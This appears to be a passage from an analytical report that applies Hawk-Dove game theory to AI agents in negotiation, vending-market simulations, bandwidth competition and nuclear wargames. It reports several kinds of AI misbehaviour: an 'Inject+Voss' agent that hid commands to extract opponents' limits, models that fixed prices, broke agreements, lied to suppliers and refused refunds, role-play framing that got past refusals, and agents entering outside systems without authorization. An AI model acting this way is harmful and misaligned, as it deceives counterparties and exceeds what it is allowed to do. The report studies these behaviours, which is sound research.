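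Population size alone does not convincingly explain why the studies disagree. In the calculations by Huynh and colleagues, the larger population favored a more cooperative model at moderate and high risk. Nobody has tested the effect of the selection rule by applying both rules to the same strategies. The studies may also disagree partly because they measure different things. The Moran studies measure which attitude wins, which can be a poor guide to how well the population does, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's rewritten strategies show.

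Studies also disagree about which developer's models cooperate most. Gemini looked less cooperative than OpenAI's models in the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, and Zúñiga Bolívar found the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. But an earlier study that Zúñiga Bolívar cites, in which players decide whether to donate to each other, ranked Claude as the most cooperative, followed by Gemini and then GPT.

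Zúñiga Bolívar says the outcome correlates most strongly with the provider but cautions that the design can't isolate the provider's effect. In the May study, each company's model also translated its own strategies into code, so a low score could reflect poor programming. Results also differed between the two Google models. With the direct prompt, an equal start and no errors, aggressors won 2% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

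The evidence is better for the effects of match length, error rate, starting mix and prompt, because researchers varied each while keeping the model the same. Each changed the outcome substantially.

### What carries over to Hawk-Dove

None of these studies evolved a mixed population of different developers' models playing Hawk-Dove. The three-developer tournament used the prisoner's dilemma, and Huynh and colleagues used a game about shared risk. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves mixed populations to future work in both studies.

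Of the results from the Moran studies, the success of cooperators carries over least to Hawk-Dove. Aggressors in those populations did worst relative to cooperators when they were rare, whereas hawks do best when they are rare. The cooperative strategies held out because they retaliated. Doves do not retaliate, so this result is little guide to how a population of them would fare.

The share of runs that each type wins would also be misleading in Hawk-Dove. Suppose V is 2, C is 10 and each agent gets an extra 5 points per meeting to keep all scores positive. In a population of 12, hawks outscore doves whenever there are three or fewer hawks, so a mix should persist. Yet a Moran process that starts with four hawks ends with only doves in about 95% of runs, because the number of hawks stays so low that chance eventually removes the last one. The simulation then stops, but in a real market someone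 could introduce a new hawk the next day, and it would immediately earn more than the doves around it.

Errors should also hurt retaliators in Hawk-Dove, probably more than in the prisoner's dilemma. With a 10% error rate, two agents that copy each other's last move would clash in a quarter of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, errors cut such a pair's average payoff from 3 to 2.25. In Hawk-Dove, with a prize of 2 and a cost of 10, errors would cut the average from 1 to −0.25, so each agent would do better to yield every time. Retaliators that protect a population from hawks therefore need some way to recognize errors or to stop a cycle of retaliation.

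The models' weak response to risk also affects selection. If models press their claims equally often however damaging a fight would be, the share of hawks can move toward V/C only when businesses change their prompts or replace their models.

Gemini's takeover in the short matches would probably not last in Hawk-Dove, because a model that yields does better than the hawks once nearly every agent is a hawk.

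## How often do agents clash in bargaining and competition for shared resources?

In a negotiation, the number of hawks it takes to make yielding a better strategy than pressing depends on how much the hawks demand. Few talks fail if hawks ask for slightly more than half, but most fail if they ask for nearly everything.

### How greed affects the breakdown rate

In the earlier market example, hawks left doves 30 of 100 tokens. More generally, suppose the surplus is 1 and a hawk demands a share h, leaving a dove 1 − h. Then V is 2h − 1 and C is 1, so by the V/C rule the stable proportion of hawks is 2h − 1. Talks break down when two hawks meet, which happens in (2h − 1)² of meetings.

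| Hawk's demand (h) | Left for a dove | Stable share of hawks | Talks that break down | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 40% | 16% | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 0.32 |

This mix is stable only if every hawk keeps making the same demand. A hawk gains by asking for slightly more than the others, because doves still accept and other hawks would have refused anyway. Hawks' demands therefore tend to rise to the most that doves will accept. If doves refuse anything below 0.4, hawks end up demanding 0.6 and 4% of talks fail. If doves accept as little as 0.3, hawks end up demanding 0.7 and 16% fail.

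Doves do better as a group if they all hold out for more, but a single dove that refuses a hawk's offer loses the deal. A platform could set a minimum share for each side, but it would need to know the size of the surplus, which depends on limits that buyers and sellers usually keep private.

### A tournament of negotiating prompts

Language models don't seem very greedy by default. In Affonso's study of 25 models, average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. Hard bargaining may depend more on users' instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues tested this in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), recruiting 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents.

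Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the final round paired each agent with every other. In one scenario, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of a chair. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate, and both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues. The agents' standard instructions allowed them to walk away. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations in all. The version later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan, so its results may differ somewhat.

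Vaccaro and colleagues don't give an overall impasse rate, but their counts imply that 32% of the chair negotiations and 31% of the others ended without a deal. They had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and competitiveness. This is what their estimates imply for a prompt that scores 100 instead of 0:

| Outcome | Effect of warmth | Effect of dominance |
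|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal on the chair | Rises from about 55% to 73% | Not significant |
| Value claimed in the chair sale | Not significant | Not significant |
| Chance of a deal in the other scenarios | Rises from about 57% to 73% | Not significant |
| Points in the other scenarios, all talks | +259 | Not significant |
| Points in the other scenarios, deals only | −61 | +41 |

For scale, an agent with zero on both traits had an estimated score of about 1,200 points across all talks and 1,800 when it reached a deal.

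In the Hawk-Dove model, a hawk gets more from each deal but reaches fewer deals. Dominant agents fit only half of this pattern. They got slightly better terms in the scenarios with several issues but reached about as many deals as other agents. Cold agents fit it better, since they reached fewer deals and earned more from each. In the scenarios with several issues, they ended up with fewer points overall. Hawks in the model do worse than doves when they exceed their stable share of the population. They could have exceeded it here, because nothing in the final round replaced losing prompts with winning ones.

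A warm prompt can still call for hawkish demands. One called "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth, but its instructions were to thank the other side constantly and then offer $0 for a table. The ratings measured the prompt's style, which can differ a lot from what the agent demands. The prizes also discouraged hawks, because the rankings counted the other side's satisfaction as well as how much an agent won.

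The agent that claimed the most value used a tactic that the Hawk-Dove game does not model. Following a prompt called "Inject+Voss", it hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal what they were willing to offer. If an opponent then proposed less, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept. An agent that knows its opponent's limit can demand almost everything without risking a breakdown. Opponents' ratings put Inject+Voss in the bottom 4% of agents, so it lost the overall prize. If customers never saw such ratings, there would have been little reason to stop using the tactic.

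The overall winner prepared at length before each negotiation and guarded its plans against this kind of attack. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, so an agent can get good terms without many failed talks.

The tournament shows that prompts alone can produce large differences in how often copies of one model reach a deal. Because every agent ran on the same model, it can't show whether agents from different developers clash more often.

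### Why talks fail

Talks can fail because two hard bargainers refuse to give way, because an agent negotiates badly, or because no deal is possible. Only the first is a clash in the Hawk-Dove sense, but the tournament's impasse rate combines all three.

If every failed chair negotiation had been a clash, about 57% of the agents would have been hawks. At a stable mix, they would have been demanding 78% of the surplus. But suppose instead that no deal is possible in 10% of meetings, that agents bungle 10% of the remaining talks, and that 40% of agents are hawks demanding 70%. The share of talks that fail is then

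1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.84 = 32%,

the same as in the tournament, but clashes account for only 13 of those 32 percentage points.

Some talks fail because an agent makes a mistake or because no deal would be acceptable to both sides. If these failures affect hawks and doves equally, they reduce both payoffs by the same proportion and don't change the stable share of hawks. A market could therefore have many failed talks and very few hawks.

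No deal is possible when the most a buyer can pay is less than the least a seller can accept. One agent in the tournament reached a deal 81% of the time, so a deal can have been impossible in at most 19% of its meetings. All the agents faced the same scenarios, and if the 19% limit holds for the others too, at least 12 percentage points of the overall impasse rate came from how agents behaved.

An incompetent agent should fail with all kinds of partners. The tournament had at least one likely example, a prompt called "Loser" that told its agent to be the worst negotiator possible. The agent scored zero for both warmth and dominance, so any deals it lost would have made cold agents look worse without providing evidence about hawks.

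Whether agents clash depends on both of them. Two hawks should fail to reach a deal much more often than their results against other opponents would suggest, while each does well against doves. Vaccaro and colleagues related the outcome of each negotiation to the traits of one agent at a time, which can't reveal this pattern. Every agent met every other, so a researcher could probably test for it in their data by checking whether deals fail most often when both sides open with high demands, after removing meetings in which the two sides' limits ruled out a deal.

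### Trading in a company marketplace

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should bargain. The agents, each with a budget of $100, then negotiated in a Slack channel without human involvement. In the run that determined who got what, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The other items may have gone unsold because nobody wanted them, rather than because negotiations failed.

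Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its most powerful model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

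These deals favored Opus, and the simplest explanation is that it was better at negotiating. A hawk gets better prices by risking more failed talks, but people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents, so Opus wasn't behaving like a hawk.

In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly affect whether it sold an item or the price it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for what they sold, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. In Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, by contrast, prompts mattered a great deal. Both results may be right, because the tournament compared elaborate prompts that people had refined in practice rounds, while Anthropic's participants gave brief instructions to agents that were trading with their coworkers.

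People with the weaker agent often didn't notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant perfectly fair. This supports the earlier argument that households are slow to abandon a vendor whose agents get worse results.

All of these agents came from one developer. *PieArena* is better suited to comparing developers, because it has language agents negotiate with copies of themselves, other agents and people in scenarios from business-school courses. However, *PieArena* ranks agents by payoff, and a low payoff can result from either a bad deal or no deal. To measure clashes, *PieArena* would need to report how often each pairing failed to reach a deal when both sides could have accepted one.

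### Competing vending machines

Models from different developers have competed directly in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Each model runs a vending machine at the same location and tries to end with as much money as possible. Futurism reports that Andon Labs expected this setup to produce price wars.

In July 2026, the competitors in a simulated vending competition were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They could email each other under human pseudonyms. TechFeed reports that they knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, at $11,182, but TechFeed lists the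 same figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a business alone.

The models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. Sol cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes.

This pricing game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to Hawk-Dove. Suppose that 90 customers a day all buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly if prices are equal. At $2.15, each of the three vendors earns $19.50 a day. If only one vendor drops to $2.14, it earns $57.60 and its rivals earn nothing. If the rivals match the lower price, each vendor earns $19.20. A vendor therefore earns more by undercutting than by keeping the agreement, and a vendor that is undercut does best by cutting its price too.

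A price war becomes Hawk-Dove only when prices fall below cost. At $1.40, each vendor would lose $3 a day by continuing to sell and nothing by pausing sales, so a vendor would do better to yield if the others were certain to continue. Customers gain from a price war, at least while it lasts, whereas a failed negotiation benefits nobody, so counting both as "conflicts" would be misleading. It would also be misleading to count price cartels as peaceful outcomes.

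We also can't tell from the final balances how much the models lost by fighting. Opus 5 earned over a third less in the Arena than it did alone, but it was also sharing customers with two other machines. Running the same three models without email, with each setting its prices independently, would help separate the two effects.

Behavior also differed between versions of the same company's models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier versions, and that it made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to more aggressive tactics. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. In one case, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock and dictate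 the competitor's prices.

Aggressive tactics don't always win. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics" while Opus lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison. These reports mostly describe striking incidents in a few runs, so they show that models from different developers collude, cheat and undercut each other, but not how often.

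### BBR and CUBIC on the internet

Programs that differ in aggressiveness have competed for internet bandwidth for years. Computers that share a link each use a congestion-control algorithm to decide how fast to send data. If they send too fast, packets wait in a buffer, and the link drops packets once the buffer is full. CUBIC, the older of two widely used algorithms, speeds up until it loses a packet and then cuts the amount of data in transit to 70% of its previous level. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates how much the link can carry and sends at about that rate. Its first version mostly ignores lost packets.

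Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) asked in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* whether BBR would replace CUBIC entirely. Companies including Dropbox and Spotify had switched to BBR for its higher speeds, and one study estimated that it carried more than 40% of downstream traffic by late 2019. A few BBR connections among many CUBIC ones get far more than an equal share of the link. But BBR limits how much data it keeps in transit, so doubling the number of BBR connections less than doubles their combined share.

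Suppose ten connections share a link of 100 megabits per second. If two use BBR and together take 40, each gets 20, and the eight CUBIC connections get 7.5 each. If eight use BBR and together take 70, each gets 8.75, and the two CUBIC connections get 15 each. Websites would switch to BBR in the first case and back to CUBIC in the second. The stable mix lies in between, where every connection gets 10.

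Mishra and colleagues checked this by running every possible split of 50 connections between CUBIC and BBR and looking for splits in which no connection would gain by switching. The results generally matched their model, except when buffers were very large. The stable mix contained more CUBIC connections when the buffer was larger. In a test with 30 connections and three different delays, the connections with the shortest delays stayed with CUBIC. Mishra and colleagues predicted that BBR was unlikely to replace CUBIC completely in the near future.

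As in Hawk-Dove, the aggressive strategy does best when it is rare and loses its advantage as it spreads. The main difference is that connections still get equal shares of the link when they all use BBR, whereas two hawks destroy part of what they are fighting over. In the bandwidth example, the average connection gets 10 megabits per second whatever the mix, so an excess of BBR redistributes speed without reducing the total. CUBIC also isn't really a dove, because it keeps speeding up until the buffer overflows and takes more than its share when most competing connections use BBR.

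Aggression does cause some harm on the internet. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) summarizes earlier modeling that found high packet loss with the first version of BBR. This loss can affect every connection on the link, including those that use CUBIC, so part of the harm resembles the harm to outsiders that the Hawk-Dove payoffs leave out.

The prediction of a lasting mix has drawn two main challenges. In a mailing-list thread that Taht (2022) started about the paper, Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's designers, pointed out that the analysis concerns long transfers that have settled into a steady rate. A web page may finish loading before that happens. Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023) argue from experiments for the outcome in their title, *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*. This is compatible with the model of Mishra and colleagues, in which everyone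 switches to BBR if it keeps its advantage at every mix. Different parts of the internet could therefore end up with different mixes, and so could markets for AI agents if the stakes vary, along with how much agents lose when a deal fails.

Some networking researchers also doubt that competition between algorithms still determines how much bandwidth most connections get. If it rarely does, websites have little reason to switch algorithms, and the mix in use may stay far from the predicted one.

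Google's second version of BBR responds more to packet loss than the first, according to modeling summarized in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*. Unlike Waymo's updates, this update made an aggressive program yield more.

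## How often do agents clash in simulated crises and security settings?

Pressing too hard can slow a program competing for bandwidth or lose a negotiating agent a deal, but the loser of a military crisis or cyberattack can lose far more. Since the stable share of hawks is V/C, larger losses (C) should make hawks rarer. Yet language models escalate in many simulated crises, partly because the winner of a fight often loses little under the simulation's rules.

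### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both models chose simultaneously from 30 options. Payne based these on Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, a Cold War ranking of steps from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Every option had a value that the models couldn't see:

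| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture | −95 to −5 |
| Return to the starting positions | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear signals and threats | 125 to 350 |
| Tactical nuclear strike | 450 |
| Wider nuclear strikes and threats against cities | 575 to 950 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1,000 |

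Each model also announced a move before acting, but could then make a different one. The opponent saw the announcement only after both had acted, so a model could use announcements to build a reputation but not to warn its opponent in time.

The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game. One side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, whereas Hawk-Dove depends on an outcome that is bad for both. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a win after a nuclear exchange counted as much as a win without firing. A model playing only to win therefore had less reason to yield than an agent facing a hawk in Hawk-Dove.

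### How often both sides escalated

Both sides made at least a nuclear threat in 95% of games. Payne doesn't report how often both went as far as a nuclear strike, but the published rates imply that both reached 450 or higher in 12 of the 21 games, or 57%. Counting each side of each game separately, Claude reached that level 12 times out of 14, Gemini 11 times and GPT-5.2 9 times, for a total of 32. At least one side reached it in 20 games, so the remaining 12 must come from games in which both did. Some of the options above 450 are threats, so the share of games in which both sides launched strikes may be slightly lower.

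That rate is high partly because each side had many chances to escalate in a game that could last 40 turns. Payne counts 28 choices of 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. Choices on final turns could add at most 42 more, so between 4% and 11% of all decisions were at this level.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose, a return to the starting positions, made up about 7% of actions. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other chose a lower action next 25% of the time. After moves at 450 or higher, this fell to 18% according to Payne's main text, or 14% in the appendix. These figures overstate yielding, because a side that drops from a nuclear strike to a conventional assault is still fighting.

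### Announcements, deadlines and accidents

The models differed in how closely they stuck to their announcements and in how they responded to a deadline:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted roughly as announced | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Went further than announced | 18% | 24% | 10% |
| Average action, no deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action, deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |
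| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Claude's overall rate combines different behavior in minor and major moves. It did what it announced 84% of the time when its actions were below 200, but went further than announced in 70% of those between 200 and 500. An opponent that relied on Claude's record in minor moves could easily misjudge what it would do in major ones.

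GPT-5.2's behavior changed most under a deadline. In one 20-turn game, it showed relative restraint for 18 turns and then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, while Gemini was predicting that GPT-5.2's threats were a bluff. A deadline can have this effect because damage to a side's forces in the last turn no longer matters if that side will lose anyway when the game ends.

The deadline may not be the only cause, though. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and in one of these the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. GPT-5.2's losing record without deadlines also comes from only four games, three of them against Claude.

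Accidents escalated some games beyond what either model had chosen. When a model chose a nuclear option, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the affected model was told that this was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and opponents treated these moves as deliberate.

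Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents, which happened after GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in another. Gemini chose the third deliberately. A forum post about the study is titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, but three cases are too few to support a ratio. The accidents show that a model can risk all-out war without choosing it. Choosing 950, one step below all-out war at 1,000, carried at least a 5% chance of reaching it.

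### The attack-or-wait game

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* covers many more games in a much simpler setting. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games in each of four versions, for a total of 320. The first attack ended each game. These are the results for the 80 games in each version:

| Version | Games with an attack | One attacker | More than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
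| Two agents, unknown length | 52 | 25 | 27 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 | 14 | 51 |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 80 | 28 | 52 |
| Two agents, unknown length, with messages | 34 | 27 | 7 |

Both agents attacked in 34% of games in the basic version, but this isn't a Hawk-Dove clash rate, because the prompt ranked being attacked while waiting as the worst outcome and mutual attack as the second worst, as in a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 explained one attack by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which would be false in Hawk-Dove, where mutual attack is the worst outcome.

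The prisoner's dilemma ranking also helps explain why every game of known length ended in an attack, because an agent that reasons backward from the last period should attack from the start. In Hawk-Dove, an agent that expects its opponent to attack should give way, so a known end doesn't have to lead to a fight.

The study also seems to have paired each model only with itself, which raises the rate of mutual attack because aggressive models always met aggressive models. In the basic version, 79 of the 160 agents attacked, nearly all of them in the first period, when they knew nothing about their opponents. If the four models had met at random, both sides would have attacked in about 24% of games instead of 34%.

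Letting agents exchange messages cut mutual attacks from 27 to 7 but left one-sided attacks almost unchanged. This would be a large gain in Hawk-Dove, where only mutual attacks are clashes. But 33 of the 34 attacks came in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages, so the content of the messages can't explain most of the drop. Agents may have been more willing to wait because they knew they would be able to talk, or the change in the prompt may have affected them in some other way.

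### Can a model be called a hawk or a dove?

Claude Sonnet is the clearest case of a model that looks like a hawk in one game and a dove in another. In Payne's tournament, it escalated heavily with or without a deadline. In the attack-or-wait game, it was the least aggressive of the four models and never attacked in either two-agent version of unknown length. But when it knew the game would last ten periods, all of its games ended in an attack. The two studies may have used different versions of Sonnet, which could explain the difference between them but not the change within the second study.

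GPT-5.2 looked like a dove in Payne's games without deadlines, but not in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on its last move against a rival that couldn't retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, so C was effectively zero and the test measured whether a model would attack when fighting carried no risk. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every condition, even when its country was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its country was already winning.

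The language of the prompt can change whether a model is labeled a hawk or a dove. When the two countries were evenly placed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. But most of the models that launched nearly every time in English did so in the other languages too.

A model may also give different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, including 76 crisis scenarios. They asked every question five times with the options in random order. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

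Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely of the eight models to recommend no escalation, at 58% of answers, and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9%. This resembles a mixed strategy more than a fixed type. However, a mixed strategy in Hawk-Dove would have to respond to V and C, and random variation between answers doesn't show that a model adjusts how often it presses to suit them.

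An agent's recommendations also vary with the side it represents. Jensen and colleagues found that the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Such differences may reflect the countries' actual policies. They also suggest that the same model, used as a commercial agent, could press harder for one client than for another without being told to.

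"Hawk" and "dove" therefore describe how a model behaves in a particular situation with a particular prompt. A platform that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would badly underestimate how hawkish it becomes when time runs out.

### Does role-play produce the escalation?

These models may escalate because the prompts cast them as leaders who can't afford to look weak. Payne's prompts give this objection some support. The prompts included warnings that backing down would cost the country its allies or invite challenges around the world. They also described one leader as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini used that phrase to explain its own behavior, so it may have been following the character description when it behaved erratically. Claude also cited its unpredictable reputation when it played that leader.

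Payne replies that each model played both leaders and that the models behaved very differently under the same prompts. This is good evidence that the prompts didn't cause all the differences between models, but it doesn't show that the roles had no effect on how far the models escalated. Of the 46 turns with accidents, 34 affected the side cast as the aggressor, which Payne attributes to that side's more frequent nuclear moves. Every scenario also presented defeat or weakness as disastrous, and this wording may be a large part of why the models never made concessions.

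Role-play can also get an answer from a model that would otherwise refuse. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike but chose a move when the prompt framed the decision as part of a board game. Instructing Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English then raised its launch rate from 40% to 93% in the scenario where its country was already winning. Small prompt changes unrelated to aggression can therefore change these rates substantially.

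Other results suggest that dramatic wording isn't always enough to make models escalate. Jensen and colleagues expanded some crisis prompts with sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. The version with a strategic strike significantly increased nuclear recommendations in three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries through a border crisis. The researchers were surprised that the players avoided war over several turns, although the players did stage nuclear demonstrations.

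In a 2024 experiment described in a Stanford HAI policy brief, researchers told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences. Most of the models still escalated, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of that work. But the models may not have believed the researchers, and an agent that controls real systems might behave differently.

A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly argues that wargames between language models provide data about language models, not human conflict. That data is still relevant to a report on AI agents. Deployed agents also work from prompts that give them a role and a goal, so their behavior under such prompts matters, but few will be told that their country is about to be destroyed. The 57% rate of mutual escalation is therefore a poor estimate of how often commercial agents would clash. However, GPT-5.2's shift is a reason to doubt that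 models that yield by default will still do so under pressure.

### What V and C become in security

When two agents compete for a computer system, one usually controls it already and the other is trying to get in. These fixed roles let each side settle into a different strategy, as buyers and sellers can. The prize and the cost of a fight can also differ between them. Let V<sub>A</sub> and C<sub>A</sub> be the attacker's values, and let y be the probability that the defender fights back. By pressing instead of yielding, the attacker gains

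(V<sub>A</sub> − C<sub>A</sub>y)/2.

If C<sub>A</sub> is smaller than V<sub>A</sub>, this is positive even when the defender is certain to fight, so a reputation for fighting back won't deter the attacker. The defender has to make the system less valuable to the attacker or increase the attacker's losses from a failed attack.

Software agents may have an unusually low C<sub>A</sub>. An animal that loses a fight may be injured for life, but an operator can restart an agent from a backup or run another copy. If the agent's instructions or training count only the damage that a restart can't undo, it will act as if C were smaller than it is. Let C′ be this perceived cost. The stable share of hawks among evenly matched agents becomes V/C′, while each fight still does damage C, so the average loss per meeting is

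(V/C′)² × C.

With a prize of 2 and a real cost of 10, this is what happens as the perceived cost falls:

| Perceived cost (C′) | Hawks | Meetings that end in a clash | Real loss per meeting | Payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 40% | 16% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 10 | −4 |

Each halving of the perceived cost of fighting quadruples the loss per meeting, until every agent is a hawk. A real fall in the cost does less damage because it also makes each clash less harmful. If the actual cost, C, fell to 4, the loss per meeting would be 1.0 instead of 2.5.

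Whether the error lasts depends on who is harmed by the fighting. If the agents' owners bear all the harm, they have reason to correct agents that fight too often, and the share of hawks should fall back toward 20%. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, the low estimate of harm isn't an error from the owners' point of view, and they have little reason to change anything.

Uncertain attribution also weakens retaliation. Suppose that a share r of a peaceful population would fight back but can identify the attacker only with probability a. If an unidentified attacker keeps the prize without a fight, retaliators keep hawks out only when

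r × a > V/(V + C).

The right-hand side is the same threshold as before, one-sixth in the usual example. If victims identify the attacker half the time, one-third of the population must be willing to retaliate. If they identify the attacker less than one time in six, hawks can invade even when everyone retaliates. Retaliating against the wrong agent would make matters worse by starting a fight with an agent that had done nothing.

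In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems without authorization. These incidents show that agents can be aggressive without being told to, but they count as clashes only if a rival agent was defending the system. Calculating a clash rate would also require knowing how often agents met and one of them backed down.
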